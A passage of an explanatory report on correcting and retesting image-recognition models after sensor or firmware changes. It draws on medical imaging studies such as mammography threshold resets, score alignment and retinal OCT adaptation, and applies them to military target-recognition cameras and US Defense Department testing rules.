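| Partly retrained model | A modest number of labelled images | Unfamiliar appearance, including the worse ranking it causes | New features that the unchanged layers cannot use |
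| Fully retrained model | Many labelled images | Most failures, if the images contain enough information | Gaps in the new training data |

None of these remedies can restore detail that the new sensor fails to record. If the model's AUC on labelled images from the new sensor is unchanged, one of the first two remedies is probably appropriate, and if it is lower, one of the other three probably is.

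### Resetting the threshold from live results

In Scotland, separate thresholds for the two software versions reduced recalls, but choosing them required confirmed cancers from the updated machines, and few were available. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, reset thresholds before most outcomes were known. They ran Google's mammography system at 12 sites of two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24, without letting it affect anyone's care. Its initial thresholds came from images taken around 2016.

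After about two weeks, the researchers compared the system's recall rate with the first human reader's. They then adjusted the thresholds, aiming to keep the system within two percentage points of the reader.

| | AI, initial threshold | First reader, same period | AI, new threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

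The first attempt at setting a new threshold met the target at service 1 but not at service 2. A new threshold was still a suitable remedy, because the system's AUC was 0.98, the same as in an earlier test on stored images.

The machines' share of the problem is less certain. On the stored images, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged with a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged with an older one, but these were different women. Kelly and colleagues also point to changes over the eight years in the women attending and in the human readers' habits. They expect new thresholds to compensate for moderate changes and think large changes in image acquisition may require retraining.

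A recall rate is quick to measure but doesn't show how many cancers the system misses. The trial included only 73 cancers in 9,266 cases, and results varied considerably from week to week. Suppose a service screens 1,000 women a week, 8 of whom have cancer. If the recall rate doubles from 5% to 10%, recalls rise from 50 to 100 a week, far more than the normal fluctuation of about 7. If the system's detection rate falls from 90% to 70%, the number of cancers it finds drops from about 7 a week to between 5 and 6. That number normally fluctuates by almost 3 a week, so the drop could go unnoticed for months. It would take about 11 weeks for the total shortfall to reach twice the normal fluctuation over that period.

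### Aligning scores without labels

Adjusting a threshold to restore the old recall rate keeps the share of flagged cases constant. Unsupervised prediction alignment (UPA) does something similar for every possible threshold at once. Researchers at Imperial College London and Kheiron, the maker of Mia, developed UPA and describe it in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*.

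The method starts with two sets of scores, one from the old device and one from the new. For each set, it calculates the cumulative distribution $F(s)$, the share of scores at or below $s$. It then fits a series of straight-line segments that convert each new score $s$ to the old score with the same share below it:

$$s' = F_{\text{old}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{new}}(s)\big)$$

Finally, it applies this conversion to the score of every later image from the new device and compares the result with the old threshold. For example, if 95% of scores from the new device are below 0.6 and 95% of scores from the old device were below 0.4, a new score of 0.6 becomes 0.4. The method doesn't require knowing which images show cancer.

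The researchers trained a cancer classifier and set its threshold on Hologic images so that sensitivity equalled specificity. They tested it on images from three other makers and measured Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Alignment raised the index from 0.295 to 0.651 for IMS Giotto images. The index hardly changed for Siemens images (0.599 to 0.594) or GE images (0.644 to 0.640), because alignment rebalanced sensitivity and specificity by raising one and lowering the other by a similar amount.

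The study also simulated three changes at a working clinic. Each week, the researchers refitted each scanner's alignment using its images from the previous two weeks. When a Giotto scanner gradually replaced a Hologic one, alignment prevented the imbalance between sensitivity and specificity that otherwise developed. It did the same when the clinic added the Giotto and kept using the Hologic. After the sharpening update described earlier, alignment quickly restored the balance.

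With a two-week window, however, the correction is delayed. In the first week after an update, the alignment still uses only images from the old version, and in the second week it uses a mixture of old and new. An operator who knows about an update in advance could avoid this delay by collecting images with the new version before putting it into service.

About 250 new cases, with four images each, were enough for UPA to restore the balance in the mammography tests. UPA also keeps the scores closer to their original meaning than a new threshold does. The average gap between predicted and actual cancer rates, called the expected calibration error, was 0.13 on the old device, 0.29 on the new one before alignment and 0.14 afterwards.

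Alignment doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't raise the AUC. It suited the classifiers in the study because they all ranked images from the new devices well. The Hologic-trained breast-density network had an AUC of only 0.56 on GE images, and alignment would not change that.

### What happens when the mix of cases changes?

UPA assumes that targets are about as common in the new images as in the old ones. This is reasonable for breast screening in similar populations, and in the study's mammography sets, 1.8% to 2.5% of images were positive. The assumption is much riskier for a military sensor, because the number of vehicles in view can change overnight.

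UPA can reduce accuracy when the share of images containing targets changes. In the previous section's example, the model detects 80% of targets at the original threshold and raises false alarms on 5% of images without one. Suppose that 1% of the images used for alignment contained targets, and the platform then moves to a theatre where 10% of images do. The sensor and the score distributions for targets and background stay the same. More images now receive high scores, and UPA lowers the scores, as if the sensor were at fault, until the share of flagged images returns to 5.8%. The detection rate falls to about 51%. In a move from 10% to 1%, UPA would raise the scores instead, and the false alarm rate would increase from 5% to about 12%.

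Background objects matter as well as target density. If a town contains more warm, vehicle-sized objects than a desert does, its background scores will be higher, and UPA would wrongly correct for that difference too.

If the new share of targets is known, the operator can select old images in the same proportion before fitting the alignment. If the cause of a shift is unknown, the study advises against automatic correction without further investigation. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes using UPA to detect changes in prevalence. If its correction is close to zero, prevalence has probably stayed the same. But a new scanner also causes a correction, so the operator can't tell from a large one whether the prevalence or the scanner has changed.

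*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a method intended to distinguish a change in prevalence from a change in the images themselves, without using labels. The method compares the model's scores and a more general set of image features between old and new images. If either has changed, it estimates the new prevalence from the scores, selects old images to match that prevalence, and compares again. If the features still differ, the images themselves must have changed.

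The features are needed because checking the scores alone can miss a new device. In one mammography test with 250 examinations, checking only the scores detected 25% of the scanner changes, while nearly all the feature-based checks detected at least 80%. The scores detected changes in prevalence better than the features did. The estimate of prevalence is the weak point because it comes from scores that a new sensor may also have distorted.

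Other label-free corrections can also reduce performance when one class dominates the new images. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) tested 15 networks on white blood cells from four collections that differed in scanner, laboratory and stain. One common correction rescales the features of the new images to a standard average and spread. It helped when all cell types were equally common, but lowered the average F1 score by 0.07 with a realistic mix, in which one type dominates. A version that gave each predicted cell type equal weight raised the average F1 score in all 18 combinations of collection and mix, by 0.059 on average. This version depends on the model's predictions, so it would probably work less well if the sensor change had made most of them wrong.

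In the same tests, expected calibration error rose from 0.004 on the original collection to 0.35 on the others. Rescaling the scores with labels from the original collection reduced it only to 0.32, but rescaling with a few labels from the new collection reduced it to 0.07.

### Converting images from one device's style to another's

Developers can use software to make images from the new sensor look like those from the old one before the model sees them, or to make old labelled images look like new ones and train the model on those. The second approach reuses the existing labels and doesn't alter the images the model receives in use. The University of Washington's *Training Deep Learning Models to Work on Multiple Devices by Cross-Domain Learning* describes an example with retinal scans. The researchers had labels for scans from a Heidelberg device but not for scans from a Topcon device.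 They trained one network to redraw the Heidelberg scans in the Topcon style and another to mark the retinal layers in both versions. The second network did better on real Topcon scans than one trained only on Heidelberg scans.

The converter learns the overall look of the new collection, so it may confuse content with style. If the new collection contains more diseased eyes or more vehicles than the old one, the converter may add signs of disease or vehicles to images that had none. Even a good converter may not replace labelling. In the infrared laboratory collection, training on translated mid-wave images didn't work as well as training on real, labelled long-wave images.

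Pairs of images of the same subject taken on different devices make a converter easier to train and check, and it is worth collecting pairs that include the new device. Hou and Huang tried a simple linear correction on their paired tissue scans. It reduced the difference between scanners in one model's features by 48% when the training pairs included the scanner under test and by 29% when they did not. For the other model, the reductions were 18% and 12%.

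### Retraining only part of the model

The first layers of a recognition network respond to local patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into objects. A new sensor mainly changes the local patterns. This suggests retraining the first layers and leaving the rest unchanged, whereas the usual practice is to retrain the last few.

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, compared retraining different parts of a model on tissue images from different hospitals. Accuracy was 86.2% without retraining, 90.1% after retraining the last layer, 92.3% after retraining everything and 95.6% after retraining only the first layer. On satellite images from different regions, where the buildings differed, retraining the last three layers worked best. The best part of a model to retrain may therefore be different for a new sensor than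 for a new region. The benefit of retraining only part of a model depends on having few labelled images, and in another of their tests it shrank as the number of images grew.

The best documented case of restoring performance after a device change comes from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina made with near-infrared light. The system recommends one of four actions, from urgent referral to observation only.

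The system works in two stages. A segmentation network labels every point in the scan as one of 15 classes, such as a type of tissue, fluid or an image fault. A second network takes only the resulting map of labels as input and recommends a referral. The first network was trained on 877 scans in which specialists had outlined the tissues on about three of the 128 slices in each scan. The second was trained on 14,884 scans with known diagnoses. In principle, only the first network has to be adapted to a particular device's images.

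On scans from the original Topcon device, 55 of the system's 997 recommendations were wrong (5.5%). On scans of 116 patients from a Heidelberg Spectralis, 46.6% were wrong. The Spectralis scans had higher contrast and showed some structures more clearly, but the segmentation network wrongly labeled these structures as additional layers of the retina. The system used five copies of this network, and their maps of the new scans differed widely, which could have served as a warning.

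To adapt the system, specialists outlined tissues on 527 slices from 152 Spectralis scans. The researchers added a small set of input layers for each device, so that the network could convert both kinds of scan to a common form, and retrained the first stage on old and new scans together. They left the second stage unchanged and needed no new diagnoses for training. The error rate on the same 116 patients fell to 3.4%, or 4 wrong recommendations.

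The fall from 54 errors to 4 on the same scans is too large to be due to chance. But with only 116 patients, the true error rate on the Spectralis could be between about 1% and 9%, so the result doesn't show that the system had become better there than on the Topcon.

A smaller trial used 61 scans from a third device, a Zeiss Cirrus. The unadapted system was wrong on 10 of them (16.4%), and retraining the first stage with six outlined scans reduced this to 6 (9.8%), a difference that could be chance. The trial is stronger evidence that error rates differ between devices than that six scans are enough to restore performance.

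De Fauw and colleagues also trained a single network to go straight from scan to recommendation. It had the same error rate as the two-stage system on Topcon scans, so separating the stages didn't reduce accuracy. They did not report adapting the single network to the Spectralis, so it is unclear how much of the recovery on that device came from the two-stage design and how much from the new labels.

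The second stage can use only what the map contains. If a new device reveals a useful sign that none of the 15 classes covers, retraining the first stage alone will not let the system use it.

### Retraining the whole model

Full retraining makes sense when a new sensor changes which features identify a target, as a move from mid-wave to long-wave infrared might. It needs more labeled images than other methods, and a network retrained on too few can lose useful information from its earlier training. Keeping old images in the training set helps prevent this, and is necessary anyway if both sensors stay in use. Earlier test results no longer apply to a fully retrained model, so much of the saving from reusing an existing system is lost.

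### What these remedies would require in target recognition

The easiest remedy to try is changing the model's score threshold. The operator can fly the new sensor over ground known to contain no targets and set the threshold for an acceptable rate of false alarms. But this doesn't test whether the model still detects targets, because their scores can fall while the false alarm rate stays the same. Measuring that loss requires images of real targets at known positions.

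UPA assumes that the mix of targets and background stays stable. This holds if both sensors fly together with matching fields of view, which makes UPA much safer. The system must also store the scores of candidate objects below the detection threshold, which software that outputs only detections may discard. A new camera can shift the scores of near and distant vehicles in opposite directions, so each range of distances would need its own alignment.

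Joint flights also reduce labelling work, because a label drawn on the old image can be transferred to the new one. The transfer requires precise alignment. With the 12-micrometre camera and 50-millimetre lens described earlier, an aiming error of 0.06 degrees moves a label by about 1 metre at a distance of 1 kilometre, which is about four pixels on a vehicle only ten pixels high. A delay of 50 milliseconds between the cameras adds another two pixels if the vehicle is crossing at 10 metres per second. The flights require a working old sensor, so it would be unwise to dispose of every old sensor during the upgrade.

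Stored raw data is most useful after a software update, because engineers can reprocess the old recordings and retrain the model with the existing labels. Compressed 8-bit video can't replace raw data because it has already lost some of the information the new software would process. Raw data from the old sensor can also help simulate a new sensor with more blur or noise, but it can't supply the finer detail that a better sensor would capture.

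Partial or full retraining needs labelled images from the new sensor, and images of foreign military vehicles are harder to collect than images of patients' eyes. A two-stage design might help here too. One network could mark parts such as wheels, hull and hot engine, and another could identify the vehicle from that map. Developers could then adapt the first network to the new sensor using labelled images of any available vehicles with similar parts. This would probably work only at shorter distances, because few parts are distinguishable on a vehicle that covers 18 by 7 pixels.

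## What should be tested again when a military platform gets a new sensor?

Test results describe a recognition model together with the sensor that supplied its images, so after a sensor change somebody has to decide how much testing to repeat. Repeating all of it is slow and expensive, but skipping it entirely leaves the operator relying on figures for a sensor that is no longer on the platform. US rules leave most of this decision to the people who run each program.

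### What US rules require after a change

The Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09* (2023) sets policy for autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and for semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. An armed vehicle whose software finds possible targets and points them out to the crew counts as semi-autonomous.

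The directive requires any change made after a weapon's initial operational tests to undergo "appropriate" verification and testing, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. A new camera is a change, and so is new firmware, the software built into the camera. But the directive doesn't define "appropriate", and safety features are only part of performance. A model that begins to miss one more target in ten might pass, because a missed target is not necessarily a safety failure.

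Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Sensors are not on this list, so replacing a mid-wave camera with a long-wave one would not trigger a review by itself, although retraining the model for the new camera might count as a change of algorithm. Before fielding, the officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in "data inputs", which is the closest the directive comes to a sensor trigger. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, and the directive does not cover unarmed platforms.

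The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of armed and unarmed systems that use AI, and concentrates on models trained with labelled examples. The test plan must include the performance measures that testers will need to re-evaluate as the system changes in service, and the manual's first example of such a change is "new sensors". The plan must also provide for monitoring changes in design or environment that may require more testing. The program manager sets the criteria that trigger a retest, so a new camera could lead to a full field trial in one program and a few hours of testing on replayed video in another.

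Neither document lists firmware or image processing as a trigger. An update like the one in Scotland, which roughly tripled a cancer detector's recall rate, would prompt a retest only if the manager had included such updates among the triggers. These are American rules, and other NATO members may set different triggers.

The directive may also change soon. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. A search of later news found no replacement. The English version, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a revised targeting doctrine in which AI would start actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical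 operational decisions. If that involvement shrinks to monitoring, crews will have fewer chances to catch errors caused by a new sensor.

Written requirements also help only if programs follow them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned ten officials who were developing ten military AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The ten were a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. A program that does not monitor its deployed model must find any sensor problem before fielding the model.

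### How hospitals grade a change

Geneva University Hospitals match the amount of retesting to the size of the change in their tissue-slide scanners. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) describes a new scanner model as a "major change" that calls for comprehensive revalidation. A replacement or upgrade within the same model may need only a limited equivalence check, in which staff scan a reference slide on both machines, compare the colours, and verify that the AI's outputs stay within preset tolerances. The guide also lists firmware upgrades as a trigger for revalidating everything that depends on the scanner, including the AI.

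The guide is one hospital's account, not a regulation. It gives no general pass marks because the acceptable loss depends on what the software is for. Some of its checks are also small. For software that detects the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, the laboratory reviews only four slides per scanner model every quarter and after events such as scanner software updates. If an update made the software miss one in ten of the positive slides it used to find, there would still be about a 66% chance ($0.9^4$) that four positive slides all passed. Such a small check can catch a serious fault, such as badly wrong colours, but probably not a moderate loss of sensitivity. The laboratory therefore also monitors the distribution of scores and the ratio of positive to negative results on about 100 slides a week.

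Janowczyk and colleagues note that software with a fixed version shouldn't drift by itself. If its outputs change, they advise restoring the input before altering the model, since an altered model may need its own validation. This is good advice when a thermal camera has received the wrong correction table, but it doesn't help with a deliberate upgrade, because restoring the old input would undo the upgrade.

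The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to AI medical devices in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Officials in a military program could similarly agree in advance that engineers may reset a model's threshold after a camera update, within fixed limits, if the model then passes a stated test on reserved images.

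Such a plan can cover only changes that somebody foresees. In Scotland, the maker of the mammography machines issued the update, but a different company made the AI, so a plan for changes to the AI would not have stopped the update. The same can happen in military programs when one contractor supplies the camera and another the recognition software, so the camera contract would have to require advance notice of updates.

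Adding support for more hardware can also require a new clearance. The FDA first cleared UltraSight, software that guides users through heart scans, in July 2023 and expanded the clearance to cover more devices in December 2025 (Kumar and Blaivas, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*).

### A graded retest

A military program could follow four steps, each more expensive than the one before: record the sensor's configuration, replay stored raw data, image the same targets with both sensors, and run field trials. The table gives a suggested stopping point for each common change.

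| Change | Configuration record | Replay of raw data | Paired captures | Field trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New processing software on the same camera | Yes | Yes | Short set, longer if exposure control or thermal correction changed | Only if earlier steps show a material change |
| Replacement camera of the same model | Yes | Only if the software version differs | Short set | Normally no |
| New camera model in the same waveband | Yes | Useful only for parts of the processing that accept old data | Full set | Yes |
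| Camera in a different waveband | Yes | Little use | Full set, usually after retraining | Yes |

Every recording should include a configuration record that lists the lens, the detector's serial number, the exposure program, the thermal correction table and its date, the gain-control settings, the processing software version, any compression or resizing, and the model's version and operating threshold. An analyst can then spot an unannounced change, as the researchers in Scotland did. The record cannot show whether a change affects recognition. It also cannot show that a lens has slipped out of focus, so it helps to store images of a fixed test panel with a sharp edge and two known temperatures.

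According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a Pentagon instruction in force since September 2026 requires teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. Recording which sensor supplies a model's images would extend this practice.

Engineers replay stored raw recordings through the old and new processing and compare the model's output for each target. Before relying on the results, they should check that the replay equipment reproduces the old outputs when it runs the old software. Otherwise, a small difference, such as in the image decoder, could look like an effect of the update.

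Replaying recorded sensor data is easy enough to do for every update, but it cannot test a new lens or detector. It also cannot fully test new exposure control, because the recording was made with the old exposure. If an update changes a thermal camera's non-uniformity correction, engineers need recordings of the data before that correction was applied. Scene-based correction depends on preceding frames, so testing it requires continuous recordings rather than single images.

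In a paired capture, the old and new cameras record the same targets at the same moment, which tests the complete imaging chain. For a firmware update, the pair can be two cameras of the same model running different versions. These should be swapped between mounts so that a difference between the units isn't mistaken for an effect of the firmware. The tests should vary distance, time of day, camera temperature and the time since the last thermal correction. Some scenes should include a fire or another hot object to test the automatic gain control.

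Testers should save the scores of all candidate objects as well as the final detections, so they can tell whether a drop in performance comes from an unsuitable threshold or from worse ranking. As in any paired test, they should also make repeat recordings with each camera. Paired recordings cannot test targets, backgrounds or weather that were absent on the day, and recordings from a fixed stand do not include the vibration of a moving vehicle.

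A field trial tests the complete system on the platform, with its tracker, displays and crew. It can reveal motion blur, delays between the camera and the software, errors during thermal correction, and operators who trust the new picture too much. A trial usually includes too few separate targets to measure a small drop in the detection rate. It also tests only the countermeasures that the opposing team thinks of and can build.

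### How many targets a retest needs

Suppose the model detects 90% of targets with the old sensor, and the program wants to notice a fall to 85%. A common standard is 5% two-sided significance and 80% power. The test then has a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when the sensors are equally good, and an 80% chance of finding a real fall to 85%. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84.

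If each sensor images a different set of targets, the number needed for each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.90\times0.10 + 0.85\times0.15\big]}{(0.90-0.85)^2} \approx 680$$

The total is about 1,360 targets. A paired test needs fewer because both sensors face the same easy and difficult targets. Let $a$ be the share of targets that the model detects only with the old sensor and $b$ the share that it detects only with the new one. The number of pairs needed is

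$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{a+b} + 0.84\sqrt{a+b-(a-b)^2}\right)^2}{(a-b)^2}$$

If the new sensor loses 7% of targets and gains 2%, the net fall is again five percentage points, and about 280 pairs are enough. The reduction in sample size is smaller when the two sensors lead to different answers more often. With a 10% loss and a 5% gain, which is about as much disagreement as among the five phones described earlier, the test needs about 470 pairs. A small pilot can estimate $a$ and $b$ before the program books a test range.

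The program should set the largest acceptable loss in detection rate before testing and require the test to rule it out. Finding no significant difference does not show that the sensors are equally good, because a test with only 30 pairs would usually find none even if the new sensor were somewhat worse. If the true detection rates are equal, with 4.5% of targets detected only by the old sensor and another 4.5% only by the new one, about 280 pairs give an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point loss. This calculation allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a sensor whose true loss is exactly five points.

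These numbers apply to one set of conditions. Near and distant vehicles need separate tests because a new camera can affect them in opposite ways. Testing four distances by day and by night makes eight groups, so 280 pairs per group would total 2,240. A program that can't collect that many should concentrate on the conditions where the sensor change is most likely to worsen recognition, such as long range with a thermal correction that is several minutes old.

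Measuring false alarms requires separate footage without targets. If the old sensor produces one false alarm an hour, detecting a rise to two an hour with the same significance and power takes roughly 24 hours of footage from each sensor. This assumes separate recordings and independent alarms, so a warm rock that sets off the model in hundreds of consecutive frames should count as one alarm.

### Why 280 frames are not 280 targets

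At 30 frames per second, a camera records 280 frames in a little over nine seconds. If the model misses a parked truck in the first frame, it will probably miss it in most of the others, because the truck, background, distance and weather are almost the same. The extra frames reduce the effect of random noise but add little evidence about how well the model detects other trucks.

Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if results from the same video are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. In a paired test, $\rho$ refers to the differences between the two sensors' results. A video of $m$ frames is worth approximately

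$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent images. Take a one-minute video of 1,800 frames, the length used in the DSIAC database. With a correlation of 0.5, it is worth about 2 independent images, so a test that needs 280 would require about 140 videos. With a correlation of 0.1, it is worth about 10, and 28 videos would do. A vehicle driving in a circle shows different sides to the camera and probably gives a lower correlation than a parked one, but testers would have to estimate the value from their own results.

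The simplest precaution is to count each pass of a vehicle as one observation. Analysts can instead use every frame but calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole videos. With either method, fifty passes by the same tank show how well the model detects that tank, with its particular paint, engine wear and stowed equipment, but not how well it detects other tanks of the same type.

The same problem affects how data is split between training and testing. The Department of Defense's manual requires an independent test set that has "no common instance" with the data used in development. Two neighbouring video frames are technically different images, so a careless reader could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Keeping each video entirely in one set or the other prevents this, and reserving whole vehicles and sites for the test set is better still.

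### Where the hospital comparison holds and where it fails

Much of the physics of medical imaging also applies to military sensors. Blur, noise, clipping and processing affect images from a slide scanner and a battlefield camera in the same way, though MRI is a much weaker comparison. The arithmetic of thresholds also applies to both fields, because it depends only on the scores, not on whether the background is healthy tissue or warm rocks.

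Ultrasound resembles military use more closely than slide scanning does, because the operator moves the probe by hand and image quality varies with the operator, the device and the patient. Kumar and Blaivas report that models trained on images from one maker's cart-based machines frequently lose several percentage points of AUC on images from handheld devices or another maker's machines. Device differences therefore still matter when the sensor is moving and operated by hand.

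An enemy can adapt to a new camera. Troops may use netting that hides heat in one waveband, set up heated decoys, or park beside burning vehicles to disturb the camera's gain control. The Department of Defense's directive requires weapons to work against adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. Hospital protocols have no equivalent requirement, since tumours do not respond to a new scanner. A sensor change also makes earlier countermeasure results unreliable. A decoy that looked wrong in mid-wave images may look convincing in long-wave ones, so testers need to include the decoys in the retest.

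Hospital equipment also works in much steadier conditions. A technician positions the patient or slide, and the scanner stays in one room. A military camera has to work through vibration, rain and dust, and at a wide range of distances, all of which can change the effect of the upgrade. For example, if the new detector has smaller pixels, the same vibration blurs the image across more of them, so a paired test from a stationary tower could favour the new camera more than a trial on a moving vehicle would.

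Labels are also harder to obtain. Geneva's laboratory receives new slides every day, and pathologists examine them as part of their routine work. Few military programs can borrow enough examples of a foreign vehicle for a test of 280 independent pairs. Substitute vehicles can reveal general losses of contrast or detail, but they can't show whether the model still distinguishes the foreign vehicle from similar ones.

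Military users often don't find out whether a recognition model was right. A crew that drives past an undetected vehicle may never learn that it was there, whereas many cancers that a screening system misses are found later, when the patient develops symptoms or attends another screening.

Before deployment, the military can compare cameras more freely than hospitals can compare X-ray machines. A test range can put a vehicle at a known position and image it with both cameras as often as the budget allows, while each repeated X-ray adds to a patient's radiation dose. Because feedback after deployment is so poor, a military program also has more reason than a hospital to test beforehand.

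### The case against retesting everything

Field trials require vehicles, crews, range time and often aircraft, and a delay can lead to deaths. If a new thermal camera lets a crew see an ambush sooner, the crew is in more danger while the camera sits in storage for six months of tests. Firmware updates make the problem worse, because with four updates a year and a four-month trial for each, testing would fall further behind every year. Units might also put off updates that fix security holes or known faults to avoid another trial.

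Current US policy gives this argument considerable weight. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approval of counter-drone systems. In it, he told officials to treat delay as an operational risk, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the official announcement. The armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that officials must reuse test results from other parts of the department and issue interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. The Pentagon reissued the memorandum in November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’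 of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

The pressure for speed extends beyond counter-drone systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a planned new process for acquiring autonomous systems, with an emphasis on rapid testing and fielding.

These arguments are strong against a full field trial for every update, but much weaker against a graded retest. Once engineers have built the replay equipment and labelled the recordings, they can test new firmware in hours or days. Paired captures take longer, but only hardware changes and the less predictable software changes need many of them. It is also reasonable to reuse earlier test results when the configuration is the same, which is another reason to record it in detail.

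The difficulty is deciding what counts as a material change. The official announcement does not define the term, and the Scottish case suggests that people cannot reliably decide by looking at the images. A replay with the actual model gives a better answer and costs little. If hardly any detections change on a sufficiently large and varied set, the program has good reason to skip the more expensive steps.

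Interim approval can avoid much of the remaining delay. The crew can start using the new camera's picture immediately, with the recognition software switched off or marked as untested until the paired captures are complete. If the old camera still works and there is room for it, the software can keep using its images until then. The Department of Defense's manual also requires test organisations to support rolling a fielded system back to an earlier version if problems appear. Rolling back is easy after a software update but much harder after a sensor change if the maintenance crew has already scrapped the old cameras.
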